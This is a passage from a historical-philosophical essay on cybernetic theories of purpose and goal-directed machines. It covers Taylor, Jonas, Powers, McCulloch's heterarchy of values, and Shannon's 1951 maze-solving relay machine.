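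This is a good challenge, because anyone who sees a purpose in the first car has the same evidence for one in the second. But that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the car's path fits a driver who only wants to frighten the man almost as well as one who wants to kill him. We would settle the matter by asking a human driver, or by finding out what he had against the man, but with the mechanical driver we would probably ask whoever built it. Taylor had warned that it was hard to pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

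### The marble in the bowl

Counting the compass needle as goal-directed made it hard to exclude other simple physical systems. Theories descended from cybernetics usually rely on two signs of a goal. A system is plastic if it can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts when something pushes it off course. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau challenges this whole family of theories with the examples of a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom from whichever side someone pushes it, and a pendulum, which returns to rest after the wind disturbs it. The marble is plastic and persistent, but nobody thinks it is trying to get to the bottom of the bowl.

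The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to repair the test by suggesting that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent of one another, unlike those of a simple pendulum. Bedau examined the possible readings of this condition and found that each one either included things like pendulums or excluded systems that do have goals.

- If the system merely needs two independent variables, hang the bob on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature.
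- If it needs two independent restoring forces, use a steel bob and put a magnet underneath.
- If those forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so do the kidneys and muscles that between them hold the water in a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent, which was supposed to be a clear case of a goal-directed system.
- If the disturbing and restoring forces must be independent of each other, most real goal-directed systems fail, because their whole job is to match one to the other.

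Bedau concluded that goals cannot be explained without values, because a system has a goal only if something about the goal is good. He also noticed that a purely descriptive test cannot identify malfunction. A broken thermostat that holds a room at 35 degrees passes the test, with 35 degrees as its goal.

The objection about malfunction is hard to answer, but the 1943 scheme had a partial defence against the pendulum examples, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had abandoned. Under that scheme a pendulum is passive, because whatever pushes the bob aside also supplies the energy for its return. A heating system, by contrast, burns its own fuel to correct an error it has sensed. Rosenblueth and Wiener could have told Taylor that the weighted wheel was passive and therefore did not qualify as purposeful, without giving up anything they needed.

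### Taylor's own account

Rosenblueth and Wiener had complained that Taylor never said what he thought purpose was. In his rejoinder, Taylor admitted that they had rebuked him "with justice", though he did not see how the omission weakened his criticisms. He called their reply lucid and agreed that it had cleared up some of his difficulties. He also accepted that we have to work out other people's purposes by watching what they do, but said that nobody has to observe his own behaviour to know his own purposes.

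Taylor held that behaviour is purposeful when the one behaving desires some future thing and believes that the behaviour will help bring it about. This excludes the clock and the weighted wheel, which have no desires or beliefs. It includes the knights' search for the Grail, since a man can desire a Grail that does not exist.

Taylor had to stretch the terms "belief" and "desire" to cover habitual and unreflective action. He used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about it, and he treated desire the same way. But if beliefs can be tacit, it is unclear why the torpedo does not tacitly believe that turning left will bring it closer to the ship. If tacit beliefs are whatever we need to assume to make sense of behaviour, Taylor's definition includes the machines he meant to exclude. If they are something more,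 he needed to say what. He was right that the 1943 definition was too loose, but under his replacement, whether a machine has purposes depends on what counts as a belief, which he left unsettled.

Taylor also noted in a footnote that the thesis was not new, since the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical one in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Nahas goes further, arguing that the 1943 paper continued a Harvard tradition of "purposive behaviourism", whose members Wiener knew from his student days. Perry himself was not convinced that a thermostat has a purpose. Its response offsets a change, but he thought it meant nothing to say that the response occurs *for the sake of* offsetting it. He thought purpose required learning, in which an animal tries one action after another and keeps the one that works. The kept action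 is then a means, because the animal selected it for its success.

### Mental terms at the Macy meetings

The Macy group had its own version of the argument. At the seventh meeting, in March 1950, Gerard complained that the members had begun by talking in an "as if" spirit but had slid into saying "is", repeating much the same statements as though they were true.

A sharper clash came a year later, at the eighth meeting, when Herbert Birch, a psychologist who studied animals, spoke about animal communication. Animals affect one another's behaviour in many ways, and Birch wanted to reserve "true communication" for cases that involve anticipation and intention. Rosenblueth and Bigelow objected to defining anything scientific in mental terms. Rosenblueth had just taken the same position in print against Taylor.

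Their own 1943 paper had a substitute for only one of Birch's two words. "Anticipation" could become "prediction", as in the cat that runs ahead of the mouse. The closest term to "intention" was "purpose", but by their definition any animal that steers by another animal has a purpose concerning it, including a male moth flying up a scent trail. Birch needed to distinguish an animal whose scent happens to attract a mate from one that is trying to tell another animal something. Objecting to the mental word was fair as a rule of method, but the paper's vocabulary has no obvious way to state that distinction.

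### Aiming at something that is not there

The knights' search for the Grail is a problem for the feedback theory in particular. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had written that for a goal to be attained "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time". A ship gives off noise and a lamp gives off light, but a Grail that does not exist gives off no signals. The search for it is still as purposeful as any behaviour could be.

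Perry had seen the difficulty in 1918, using the example of someone hunting for a pin. The person is not looking for any particular pin, and can keep looking even if there is none in the room. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem against the cybernetic account in 1959. It arises with ordinary objects as well as legendary ones, since a cat may wait at an empty mousehole, and with goals not yet reached, such as the adult form towards which an embryo grows.

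Ernst von Glasersfeld gives half of the answer in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). When we look for mislaid car keys, he argues, past experience guides us, not a future event. He cites the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff's remark that a rat that has learned to run through a maze to its food will swim there if someone floods the maze. The rat has never made those movements in the maze before, so it must have learned something other than a list of movements.

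The reply must also say what form the thing that is kept takes. William Powers, an American control theorist, held that it is a reference value, a value inside the system with which the system compares what it senses. He wrote in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose."

Cruise control in a car shows how this works. In the example from *The Things We Do*, the driver presses a button at 65 miles an hour and that speed becomes the system's goal. The system senses the car's actual speed, subtracts it from 65 and adjusts the throttle according to the difference. Suppose that the throttle starts at the position that would hold 65 on a flat road, and that for every mile an hour the car falls short, the system adds enough throttle to raise the speed by 9. Then the car reaches a hill that would slow it by 10 miles an hour if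 the throttle stayed put. The speed *s* settles where

*s* = 65 + 9 × (65 − *s*) − 10

which gives *s* = 64. The hill costs the car 1 mile an hour instead of 10. In general, if the gain round the loop is *G*, a steady disturbance shrinks to 1/(1 + *G*) of its size. The calculation assumes that the loop settles quickly instead of oscillating, an assumption Powers also makes in his own, more general algebra.

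The signal comes from the car's present speed, not from the goal of 65, which is already stored in the system. If a hill is so steep that the car can reach only 40, the system holds the throttle wide open and still has 65 as its goal. A speed the car will never reach can therefore govern what it does now without a cause in the future.

The reference value need not be an electrical signal either. *The Engineering of Purpose* discusses at some length the tank of a flush toilet, in which a float closes the valve when the water is high enough. The desired level depends on where the float sits on the link that joins it to the valve, so moving the float along the link changes that level.

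Powers's account also clears up Taylor's puzzle about the torpedo. Powers insisted that a control system controls what it senses. In the car, the throttle moves a great deal so that the sensed speed hardly changes. A torpedo that steers by sound controls the direction of the sound, keeping it dead ahead, perhaps by keeping it equally loud on both sides, and it will follow a decoy just as readily as a ship. The torpedo's own goal is therefore to keep the sound ahead, and neither the ship nor its destruction is part of that goal. Powers called the sinking of the ship a side effect, of interest to somebody outside the loop, in this case the navy, whose goal is to sink ships.

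Powers's answer puts purpose inside the object, whereas Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to recognise purpose without speculating about what was inside. He softened this by saying that an observer can find a reference value indirectly, by disturbing things and seeing which states the system acts to maintain. That works well for a speed or a temperature, but less well for the Grail. Cruise control can compare two speeds because both are quantities of the same kind, whereas a knight would need some inner specification of the Grail and a way to tell whether a cup matched it. Powers's account explains how a goal can guide behaviour when the thing aimed at is missing, but it does not by itself explain how anything inside a head comes to be about a Grail.

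### Who set the value

Cruise control is a servomechanism in McCulloch's sense because its target is set from outside, in this case by the driver who chose 65. If the goal is the reference value, then it may seem to belong to the driver rather than to the cruise control.

Powers distinguished organisms from machines by where the reference signal is set. Engineers build control systems for people to use, so they let the user set the signal with a dial or a button. In an organism, processes inside the body set it, and nobody outside can reach it directly. Powers thought a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* had misled a generation of psychologists on this point. It showed an arrow marked "input" coming in from the left, which an engineer would read as the reference signal. Psychologists took it for the stimulus, so they kept treating people as devices that respond to stimuli, even though the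 theory could have corrected that view.

His evidence was the tracking experiment, which descended from wartime studies of gunners. A subject moves a control to keep a spot of light on a mark. Psychologists called the distance between the spot and the mark the "error", but it is an error only if the subject wants the spot on the mark. The subject could instead hold it an inch to the left. Similarly, a pilot who means to lose height keeps the artificial horizon above the centre line, and a navigator steers several degrees off the compass course to allow for magnetic north. If the subject chooses the wrong position, the experimenter cannot change that choice by turning a knob and can only stop and persuade the subject to aim somewhere else.

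Powers was surely right that this is an important property of people and that the diagram hides it. It is less reliable as a way to distinguish organisms from machines. A heating controller with a timer and a weather sensor sets its own target temperature from hour to hour, inside a sealed box, by rules that an engineer wrote. Persuasion can also change a person's reference values from outside, though unreliably. One loop can set the reference value for another, and a third can set the first loop's value, but the chain has to end somewhere.

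### Jonas's argument

Jonas thought the chain could only end in something alive. He had studied under Martin Heidegger, written his dissertation on Gnosticism and left Germany before the war. He published "A Critique of Cybernetics" in 1953 and developed its ideas in a 1966 book and in later essays. The following reconstruction of his argument draws on these works and largely follows Nahas.

1. Serving a purpose differs from having one. A hammer serves the carpenter's purpose and has none itself. The torpedo serves the navy.
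2. Sensing and moving do not add up to action just because feedback connects them. In an animal something stands between the two, some interest or concern that makes what it senses matter to it. A description in terms of inputs and outputs takes for granted a purpose "interposed between them".
3. In living things this concern comes from need. An organism has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings in order to exist at all, and if it stops it falls apart. It acts because it has to go on living, and its own continued existence is the goal from which its other goals derive.
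4. The machines of cybernetics have no such need. A torpedo on a shelf will last for years without doing anything.

Therefore these machines serve purposes but do not have any.

Jonas supported the second step with the example of a ship. When a pilot steers by instruments, we readily say that the purpose is in the pilot, and we don't think that pilot and ship have merged into one purposive whole. If an automatic steering device replaced the pilot, the cyberneticians would say that purpose belongs to the organisation of sensor, coupling and rudder taken together. Jonas argued that they should then also attribute purpose to the whole system when the pilot is aboard, and that doing so is obviously wrong.

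He considered the answer that the pilot might himself be just a feedback loop that keeps the ship on course. That seems right only when the pilot is following orders, but then he is acting as a robot and the purpose is his commander's. If the commander is also a feedback loop, he needs a commander too, and the regress stops only at someone who has purposes of his own. The purpose in a feedback description therefore always comes from something the description leaves out.

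Jonas held that each of us knows from his own case that living things have such ends. He admitted that reasoning from our own experience to other organisms was "scientific high treason", but he saw no other way of knowing that purpose exists in nature. He sharply disagreed here with Rosenblueth and Wiener, who required purpose to show in the act and so could not count the agent's inner experience as evidence. If that experience is evidence, their rule leaves out the purpose they meant to study.

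### The best cybernetic answer

The 1943 paper had already accepted most of Jonas's first premise, since it denied that being useful to someone gives a machine a purpose. Something can also serve another's purpose while having purposes of its own. A sheepdog does this when it works for a farmer, and so, presumably, does the pilot under orders, who may want to avoid punishment. Showing that the torpedo serves the navy therefore does not show that it has no goal.

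A follower of Powers can reply to the second premise that the reference value stands between sensing and moving. The same speed reading makes the cruise control open or close the throttle, depending on the setting. Jonas would say that a reference value is not concern, since nothing bad happens to the cruise control if the car goes only 40. This seems to me the strongest point in his essay, because it holds no matter who set the speed.

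But the objection can be turned into a specification. An animal is in need when one of the quantities that Cannon's homeostasis keeps stable drifts too far, and it dies if the drift continues. An engineer could likewise build a machine that has to succeed in order to keep running, such as one that must find its own fuel. Its failures would then be failures for the machine as well as for its owner.

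Jonas replies that a machine that runs out of fuel is still the same machine and can be refuelled, whereas an organism that stops metabolising dies. To meet his standard, a machine would have to keep rebuilding its own parts and decay if it stopped. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who had read the Macy Transactions, pointed out that a crystal growing in a solution also builds itself. But the crystal uses up the conditions for its growth, while an organism preserves its capacity to continue. Simondon's teacher Georges Canguilhem also required that the system be able to create new norms for itself when its surroundings change.

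None of the machines discussed at the Macy meetings came close to this, so Jonas was right about them, but he did not show that no machine could do it. His third and fourth premises describe a difference between organisms and the machines of 1953 that engineers could, in principle, eliminate. Later theorists of self-maintaining agents adopted his criterion for that reason. The criterion also has trouble with purposes unrelated to staying alive. A hunger striker, for example, is highly purposeful. Jonas can reply that she could not have any ends unless she were a living creature with needs. That may be true, but it explains where purposes come from rather than what her purpose is.

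Nahas sides with Jonas and concludes that a goal must originate in an agent to whom it belongs, so modelling organisms on artefacts is backwards. This is a fair criticism of the 1943 definition, which does not distinguish a system's own purpose from one it gets from something else. It is less convincing against feedback theories in general, because they can add a condition about self-maintenance without giving up feedback.

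### Why the behaviour came to exist

In the 1970s, the American philosopher Larry Wright suggested looking at the history of the behaviour instead of its form or the creature's inner life. On his view, something behaves in a certain way for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring the goal about and occurs *because* it tends to do so.

The second condition excludes Taylor's clock and the marble. The clock stopped at midnight because a part broke, not because stopping at midnight tends to achieve anything, and the marble would roll downhill whatever that led to. The rat and the torpedo meet the condition. A rat presses a lever because pressing it has tended to produce food, and a torpedo turns towards the noise because engineers found that torpedoes that do so tend to hit ships. The search for the missing pin also qualifies, since people search drawers because doing so tends to turn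 things up, whether or not it does today. A tendency is a fact about the present, so this account doesn't require a future event to cause a present one. Perry's learning requirement is a special case of this condition.

Wright's account would also have given Rosenblueth and his co-authors a reason to count the snake's strike as purposeful although it has no feedback, since snakes strike as they do because such strikes tend to catch frogs. It would not satisfy Jonas, because it counts the torpedo as purposeful as well as the rat. It also makes purpose depend on the past, which some people find hard to accept. If lightning struck a scrapyard and assembled a perfect copy of the torpedo, the copy would chase ships exactly as the original does, but on Wright's view it would have no purpose.

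## Warren McCulloch on machines with several goals

Unlike the torpedo that Taylor and Jonas argued about, which has one goal, an animal has many and often cannot pursue two at once. Warren McCulloch took up this problem in October 1946, when he summed up the conference on teleological mechanisms that Lawrence Frank had arranged at the New York Academy of Sciences. The version printed in 1948 also carries Walter Pitts's name, though those who replied to the talk addressed only McCulloch.

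### Two questions about goals

McCulloch and Pitts held that a machine has a goal because of activity in closed circuits, and that which goal it has depends on what it can discriminate and compute. A year earlier, in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, McCulloch (1945) had attributed an aim to every feedback circuit in the nervous system, even one that amplifies a disturbance. By that standard, the circuit that makes a microphone howl when it is too near its loudspeaker would have an aim. The talk used a stricter standard, under which feedback serves its end only while it opposes the change.

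A machine can have more goals if it can compute quantities it doesn't sense directly. For example, a controller that senses temperature and humidity can calculate how muggy a room is and hold that steady. So to say what goals an animal could have, McCulloch needed to know what a nervous system can compute.

### Nerve cells as logical units

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the observation that a nerve cell either fires or does not, just as a statement is either true or false. They could therefore treat the firing of a cell as a statement and describe a network of cells with the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

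In the talk, McCulloch explained the idea with a cell C that receives signals from two sources, A and B. At any moment, C may receive a signal from A only, B only, both or neither. Without a signal, nothing excites C. In each of the other three cases, C may fire or stay silent, depending on its threshold and on whether one of the signals inhibits it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. One of these rules, firing when exactly one signal arrives, requires a small network instead of a single cell. Suppose A signals the smell of food and B the sight of a predator. If C fires for A without B, the animal can head for food that is safe to approach, a goal that neither sense could supply alone.

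If C also receives a steady background of excitation, it can fire when A and B are both silent. This brings the number of possible rules to 16 and lets the animal respond to the absence of something. McCulloch said that such a net, given memory and enough cells, could compute any computable number. *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012) quotes his 1948 remark that he and Pitts had thought they were "treating the brain as a Turing machine", the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936.

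A real brain is much more limited. McCulloch put the number of its nerve cells at about 10 billion. The eye alone has over 100 million receptors, each either signalling or not, so it can be in 2 to the power of 100 million states, far too many for a brain to have a cell for each. The retina therefore picks out coincidences and abrupt changes and sends this summary to the brain along about a million fibres from each eye, so an animal's goal cannot include anything the retina discards.

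This explains which goals are possible for a machine, but not which of them it has. A thermostat can distinguish 19 degrees from 21, but it seeks only one of them. McCulloch filled this gap in 1953 by saying that negative feedback determines the state a system seeks. But he was too confident about what he had established. According to Husbands and Holland, he told a psychiatric meeting in London in 1949 that he had shown that machines can and do have ideas and purposes. He had shown only that they can compute and correct errors, and Taylor and Jonas disputed whether that amounts to having a purpose.

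### Three kinds of loop

McCulloch sorted negative feedback into homeostatic, servo and appetitive kinds, according to where the loop runs and what sets its target. He did not insist on these divisions, and body temperature shows why, since its regulation can fit all three. Sweating is homeostatic. In a fever, signals from the immune system raise the target, so the same mechanism acts as a servo whose target is set from outside the circuit but inside the body. When an overheated dog walks into the shade, the loop runs through the dog's surroundings, which makes it appetitive.

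The appetitive kind comes closest to what people ordinarily call pursuing a goal. McCulloch reported in 1953 that the group had found it could describe such behaviour in the same terms as a self-steering torpedo, whether the torpedo steers by echoes of its own signal or by the sound of the target. He added that approach and escape differ. An animal approaching something keeps it near the centre of its field of view and can correct its course as it goes. An escaping animal loses sight of the thing, so it cannot learn in this way and may fall into a fixed routine. Wiener's light-avoiding "bedbug" had the same problem because its photocells faced forward and the cart turned them away from the lamp.

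All three kinds depend on information rather than energy, as McCulloch had said in 1946. By 1953 he was describing every signal as having two aspects, one physical and the other "mental, formal, or logical". He said this double aspect had turned the group's attention from feedback to computing machines. It also connects his two answers, because the signal that goes round a closed circuit is the same event that stands for a statement about the world in the 1943 theory.

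### When goals conflict

An animal that swallowed and inhaled at the same moment would choke. McCulloch concluded that the circuits for swallowing and inhaling must be connected, so that in a conflict one inhibits the other. The same holds when circumstances force a choice. A man driving towards a cliff must turn left or right, though it doesn't matter which.

Often one of two needs is more urgent, and the other has to wait. McCulloch thought the circuit for the postponed need stays active, so the need returns more urgent the next day and may erupt at a bad time. He regarded this as a disease of the interaction between feedback systems, distinct from the runaway oscillation that can occur in a single loop.

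In the discussion that followed, F. H. Pike of Columbia University objected to the example. Swallowing begins when something touches the lining of the throat, and breathing has its own stimuli, so Pike saw no need to assume that one inhibits the other. Pike also complained that physiologists used "inhibition" as a name for a process they did not understand. McCulloch could point to David Lloyd's demonstrations of inhibition in nerve cells as evidence that the process was real, but Pike had still found a gap in the argument. McCulloch's theory of choice assumes that an inhibitory connection exists when an animal does one thing and not another, but two acts may also fail to coincide because they need the same muscles in different positions or because their stimuli seldom arrive together.

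The engineers at the meeting were more interested in what several loops could do together. L. A. MacColl of Bell Telephone Laboratories compared a control system to someone learning to skate. Beginners hold themselves stiff, notice a fall too late and overcorrect. Practised skaters make many small, quick corrections, and MacColl presumed they had added many feedback loops. But in his 1953 summary, McCulloch warned that loops that are stable separately may be unstable when connected. He said one remedy is to combine part of the returning signal from each and subtract the total from one or more of them.

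At one of the Macy meetings, the psychiatrists asked whether some common measure could settle conflicts between human desires, as price was supposed to do in a market. Lawrence Kubie brought up urgency, listing the needs for moderate temperature, air, drink, food, sleep and sex. The most urgent need produces the simplest response, while the least urgent allows elaborate play. McCulloch replied by describing a nervous system of six cells in which no common measure was possible.

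### The six-neuron net

McCulloch had designed the network for his 1945 paper. Observing a preference requires seeing an animal choose between acts it cannot perform together. McCulloch represented such a preference with two complete feedback circuits and an inhibitory connection from the preferred one to the other. With three circuits, A, B and C, of two cells each, A can inhibit B, B can inhibit C, and C can inhibit A. An animal wired like this chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

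If a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no scale of value can describe its choices, because a scale that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. McCulloch called this arrangement a heterarchy, in contrast to a hierarchy, in which one goal outranks all the others. He thought a single real case would refute the idea that all values are amounts of one thing.

The "topology" in McCulloch's title referred to the wiring diagram. He drew the circuits nested one inside another, each inhibiting those within it. A ranking drawn this way fits on flat paper without any lines crossing. To complete a circle, the innermost circuit must inhibit the outermost, and that connection has to cross the circuit between them. McCulloch took the crossing as the mark of a system without a common scale, but it results only from the nesting. If the three loops are drawn side by side, arrows can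 join each pair without crossing. Reversing one arrow is then enough to change a ranking into a circle, and it adds no crossing. This does not undermine his argument about preference, which does not depend on the diagram.

In his 1953 summary, McCulloch said that if the organization of the six cells were left to chance, it would produce circular preference half the time. Counting the possible patterns gives a smaller figure. Each of the three pairs can go two ways, so there are eight patterns.

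| A or B | B or C | A or C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | Ranking: A, B, C |
| A | B | C | Circle |
| A | C | A | Ranking: A, C, B |
| A | C | C | Ranking: C, A, B |
| B | B | A | Ranking: B, A, C |
| B | B | C | Ranking: B, C, A |
| B | C | A | Circle |
| B | C | C | Ranking: C, B, A |

Two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three options are circular, so the chance of a circular pattern is a quarter if all eight are equally likely. McCulloch may have been thinking of an animal already known to prefer A to B and B to C, in which case the choice between A and C makes the preferences circular half the time.

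With more goals, though, his figure is too low. If there are *n* goals, the share of patterns containing at least one circle is

1 − *n*! / 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

where *n*! is the number of possible rankings. This comes to about 63 per cent for four goals, 88 per cent for five and 98 per cent for six. An animal with Kubie's six needs and random connections between them would almost certainly have a circle somewhere. Of course, neither evolution nor learning connects nerve cells entirely at random. The group asked the same thing about the pecking order of chickens, but nobody had enough data on how many circles occur in coops of different sizes.

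### The evidence from rats

In his 1945 paper, McCulloch said that experiments in aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had already produced circular preferences, but he cited none of them. In the 1946 talk, McCulloch and Pitts gave more detail about rats. An experimenter can starve rats of both food and sex until half choose food and half choose sex. If the rats then value the two equally, they should accept equal punishment to get either. According to McCulloch, they will accept far more punishment to get sex than to get food.

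McCulloch then described a circular preference. When the rats are hungry enough that almost all of them choose food over sex, he said, they still prefer sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food. If avoiding the pain is worth 5 units to a rat, sex must be worth more than 5, because the rat accepts the pain for sex, and food must be worth less than 5, because it refuses the pain for food. The rat should therefore choose sex over food, but it chooses food.

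A group of rats can have circular preferences even if each rat's preferences are consistent. If a third of the rats rank food, sex and safety in that order, a third rank sex, safety and food, and the rest rank safety, food and sex, then every choice in the circle has a two-thirds majority. If the majorities are all larger than two-thirds, some of the rats must have circular preferences. A consistent rat can make at most two of the three choices, so if 90 per cent of the same rats made each choice, at least 70 per cent of them must have had circular preferences. McCulloch wrote "almost all" about only one of the three choices, and he gave no percentages for the others.

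A defender of a single scale could also reply that the choices might not have been between the same things. Fear of a shock could spoil a rat's appetite for food more than its appetite for sex, so that food near an electrified grid would be worth less to it than food elsewhere. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to keep the hunger, the shock and the surroundings the same in all three tests. McCulloch named no experimenter and described no apparatus, so nobody can tell whether this was done, which makes the rats rather poor evidence for his idea, though they illustrate it well.

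### Savage and the single scale

McCulloch's obvious opponent in the Macy group was the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1948 Savage and the economist Milton Friedman used a single scale of utility, which measures how much a person values an outcome, to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. In his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics, Savage made consistent ranking the first postulate of rational choice. He wrote that finding that his own preferences ran in a circle would make him uncomfortable in much the same way as finding a contradiction in his beliefs.

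Savage may never have argued this out with McCulloch at a meeting. He speaks in the later Transactions, for instance to question Claude Shannon about his maze machine, but McCulloch's account of the discussion of conflicting motives names only Kubie and himself. That discussion was probably earlier, since the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* places Pitts's mathematical treatment of the pecking order, a subject McCulloch mentions in the same passage, at the fifth meeting in 1948, which has no published record. McCulloch attributed the belief in a common measure to economists, and none attended. The disagreement is therefore between published positions, and there is no good reason to describe it as a debate at the conferences.

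Part of the conflict between Savage and McCulloch is only apparent. Savage's postulates are rules for how a person ought to choose, while McCulloch was describing what an animal does, so a rat's preferences can be circular even if a rational person's should not be. But their views do conflict, because Savage and Friedman had also used utility to explain what people actually do, and McCulloch did not regard circular preference as a defect. He said it showed "consistency of a higher order".

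The usual argument for Savage's side is that someone with circular preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who holds C, will pay a penny to exchange it for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. He then holds C again and has lost three pennies. Circular preferences harm an animal less than a trader, because an animal's preferences change as it satisfies them. A rat that has eaten is no longer hungry, so its preferences no longer form a circle.

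McCulloch's own net has a worse problem when all three needs are active together. In the 1945 paper he considers them only in pairs. If each circuit is active at one moment unless the circuit that inhibits it was active the moment before, the sequence starting with A alone is A; A and C; C; B and C; B; A and B; and then A again. The net never settles, and two incompatible acts occur together at every second step. If A instead inhibits both B and C, and B inhibits C, the net settles on A within two steps from any starting point. Real nerve cells are not so neatly timed, and a real circuit might escape the loop. Still, McCulloch had said in 1946 that one circuit must dominate or we die, and none of the three does in this simple model.

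McCulloch was right on the more basic point that a machine can have several goals without a common scale for comparing them, since six cells are enough to build such a machine. But Savage has the stronger argument that lacking a scale is not an advantage. The circle of preferences is "consistent" only in that the same wiring gives the same choices each time, which would also be true of a badly wired machine.

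### What the group had agreed by 1953

McCulloch's summary for the tenth meeting lists the topics on which he believed most members had agreed. He opens by warning that their consensus had "never been unanimous" except on "the tautologies of theory" and facts that someone had personally observed. He adds that the members considered themselves grossly ignorant.

McCulloch's claims about feedback are the safest, because they are mostly definitions that engineers already used. He said that the group had defined feedback, gain and servomechanisms, applied them to machines and then to living bodies, and come to see information as the crucial variable. He claimed much less about conflicting goals. He wrote that the psychiatrists raised the question and that he "indicated" what six neurons could do, but his report of his own contribution is little evidence that anyone accepted it.

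McCulloch also recalled long discussions of how command in a group shifts from moment to moment to wherever the information needed for action is most concentrated. Jonas had argued that a chain of commanders must end in somebody with purposes of his own, but in the kind of group McCulloch described, the chain need not end in a fixed commander. "Heterarchy" has since drifted towards this broader sense. In *Rethinking cognitive architecture*, the philosopher William Bechtel (2023) calls the brain a heterarchical network because it uses several kinds of information processor, many of them outside the cortex, instead of one common design.

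McCulloch's claim that the group agreed is weakest on the nerve cell, the part of the theory in which he had the most at stake. In his summary, he wrote that the group considered discrete, all-or-none action the only way nerve cells could normally handle the amount of information they transmit. But the American Society for Cybernetics records that Ralph Gerard had told the first meeting that the brain works much more like an analogue device than a digital one, and that the members debated this at length again at the fourth. At the sixth, they discussed a message in which John von Neumann argued that the brain has too few nerve cells to account for what people can do, and that some of the work must go on inside the cells, perhaps in their chemistry. The physiologists present liked the idea. Pitts ended the discussion by showing that von Neumann had miscalculated, though this did not rule out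 a role for the cells' chemistry.

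## Claude Shannon's maze-solving machine, 1951

McCulloch's six-cell net was only a drawing, but at the eighth Macy meeting, in March 1951, Claude Shannon showed a working machine with a goal. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded information theory three years earlier. His machine had to bring a metal finger to a marked square in a maze. It got no signal from the goal until the finger touched it, whereas a torpedo detects the sound of a ship and Wiener's moth detects the light of a lamp from a distance.

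People often confuse this machine with Theseus, Shannon's more famous wooden mouse. *The Man-Machines*, a chapter in a biography of Shannon, places the mouse at the 1951 conference. Sugimoto (2010), in *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine*, used Shannon's papers to distinguish the two. The finger machine came first and is the one in the conference transcript. Shannon later adapted the design so that a magnet under the floor pulled the mouse.

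### Two procedures

The maze was a 5 by 5 grid of squares. Shannon could string wires between any two squares as partitions and pin the goal, a round piece of metal, into a socket in any square. One motor moved the finger east and west, and another north and south. When the finger touched a partition, it closed a circuit, and the motors took it back to the centre of the square. When it touched the goal, the motors stopped, a lamp lit and a bell rang.

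About 75 relays, the electromagnetic switches used in telephone exchanges, controlled the finger. Fifty of them formed the memory, two for each square. Two relays have four combinations of on and off, enough to store north, east, south or west. Each pair stored the direction in which the finger had last left its square, and the machine had no map of the partitions.

Until the finger found the goal, the machine followed an exploration procedure:

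1. When the finger enters a square, take the stored direction and turn it 90 degrees counterclockwise.
2. The first time this gives the direction the finger came from, skip it and turn another 90 degrees.
3. Send the finger that way. If it hits a partition, bring it back to the centre, turn another 90 degrees and repeat.
4. When the finger gets out, store the direction it took.

Once the finger had touched the goal, the machine switched to the goal procedure, which sent the finger in the stored direction without first rotating that direction.

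A maze of four squares is enough to show both procedures. P, Q and the goal lie in a row from west to east, and R is a blind alley north of Q. Suppose the memory of every square starts at "east" as a placeholder.

| Move | Square | Stored direction | Finger came from | What happens | Leaves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | East | – | Hits north, west and south | East |
| 2 | Q | East | West | North is open | North |
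| 3 | R | East | South | Hits north and west, skips south, hits east, north and west | South |
| 4 | Q | North | North | West is open | West |
| 5 | P | East | East | Hits north, west and south, skips east, hits the same three again | East |
| 6 | Q | West | West | Hits south | East, to the goal |

The memory now holds east for P, east for Q and south for R. If Shannon put the finger back at P, it would reach the goal in two moves instead of six. It would skip the blind alley because the finger had to leave the alley through Q, and the memory replaced each exit from Q with the next one.

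In any maze, the stored directions lead to the goal from every square that the finger visited while exploring. Suppose the finger last left some square on move 40 and went into the square next door. Unless that neighbour was the goal, the finger must have left it on move 41 or later. Each stored direction therefore leads either to the goal or to a square with a later last exit, so the route can never return to a square it has already passed through and must end at the goal.

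The exploration procedure always finds a goal that the finger can reach. If the finger moved for ever, it would visit at least one of the 25 squares again and again, and the procedure would repeatedly select every open side of that square. Each time, the finger would either leave by that side or skip it because it had just come in that way, so it would also visit the neighbouring square again and again. The same argument applies to that neighbour, and so on to every square the finger can reach, including the goal.

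According to Sugimoto, the machine typically needed 100 to 200 moves to solve a maze, and fewer than 1,000 even in the hardest maze with the worst initial memory. Shannon added the skip during development. Without it, the search took about three times as long because the finger kept revisiting places it had already searched.

Mathematicians have since studied the procedure without the skip under the name "rotor walk", though they may not have taken it from Shannon. *The range of a rotor walk* (2014) proves that such a walk visits every square within *D* × *E* moves, where *D* is the greatest distance between two squares and *E* is the number of openings, counted once in each direction. The limit is 8 × 80 = 640 moves for a 5 by 5 grid with no partitions inside it, and 24 × 48 = 1,152 for a single corridor winding through all 25 squares.

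### The vicious circle

Shannon then demonstrated how the machine could fail. In the first maze, the solution ran from square A to B to C and on to the goal. He moved the partitions so that the finger could no longer leave C by the old route and had to turn into a fourth square, D, which led back to A. The stored direction at A still pointed to B, so the finger kept circling through the four squares. Shannon called this "a vicious circle, or a singing condition", using the telephone engineers' word for a line that howls because of feedback, and the physiologist Ralph Gerard called it a neurosis.

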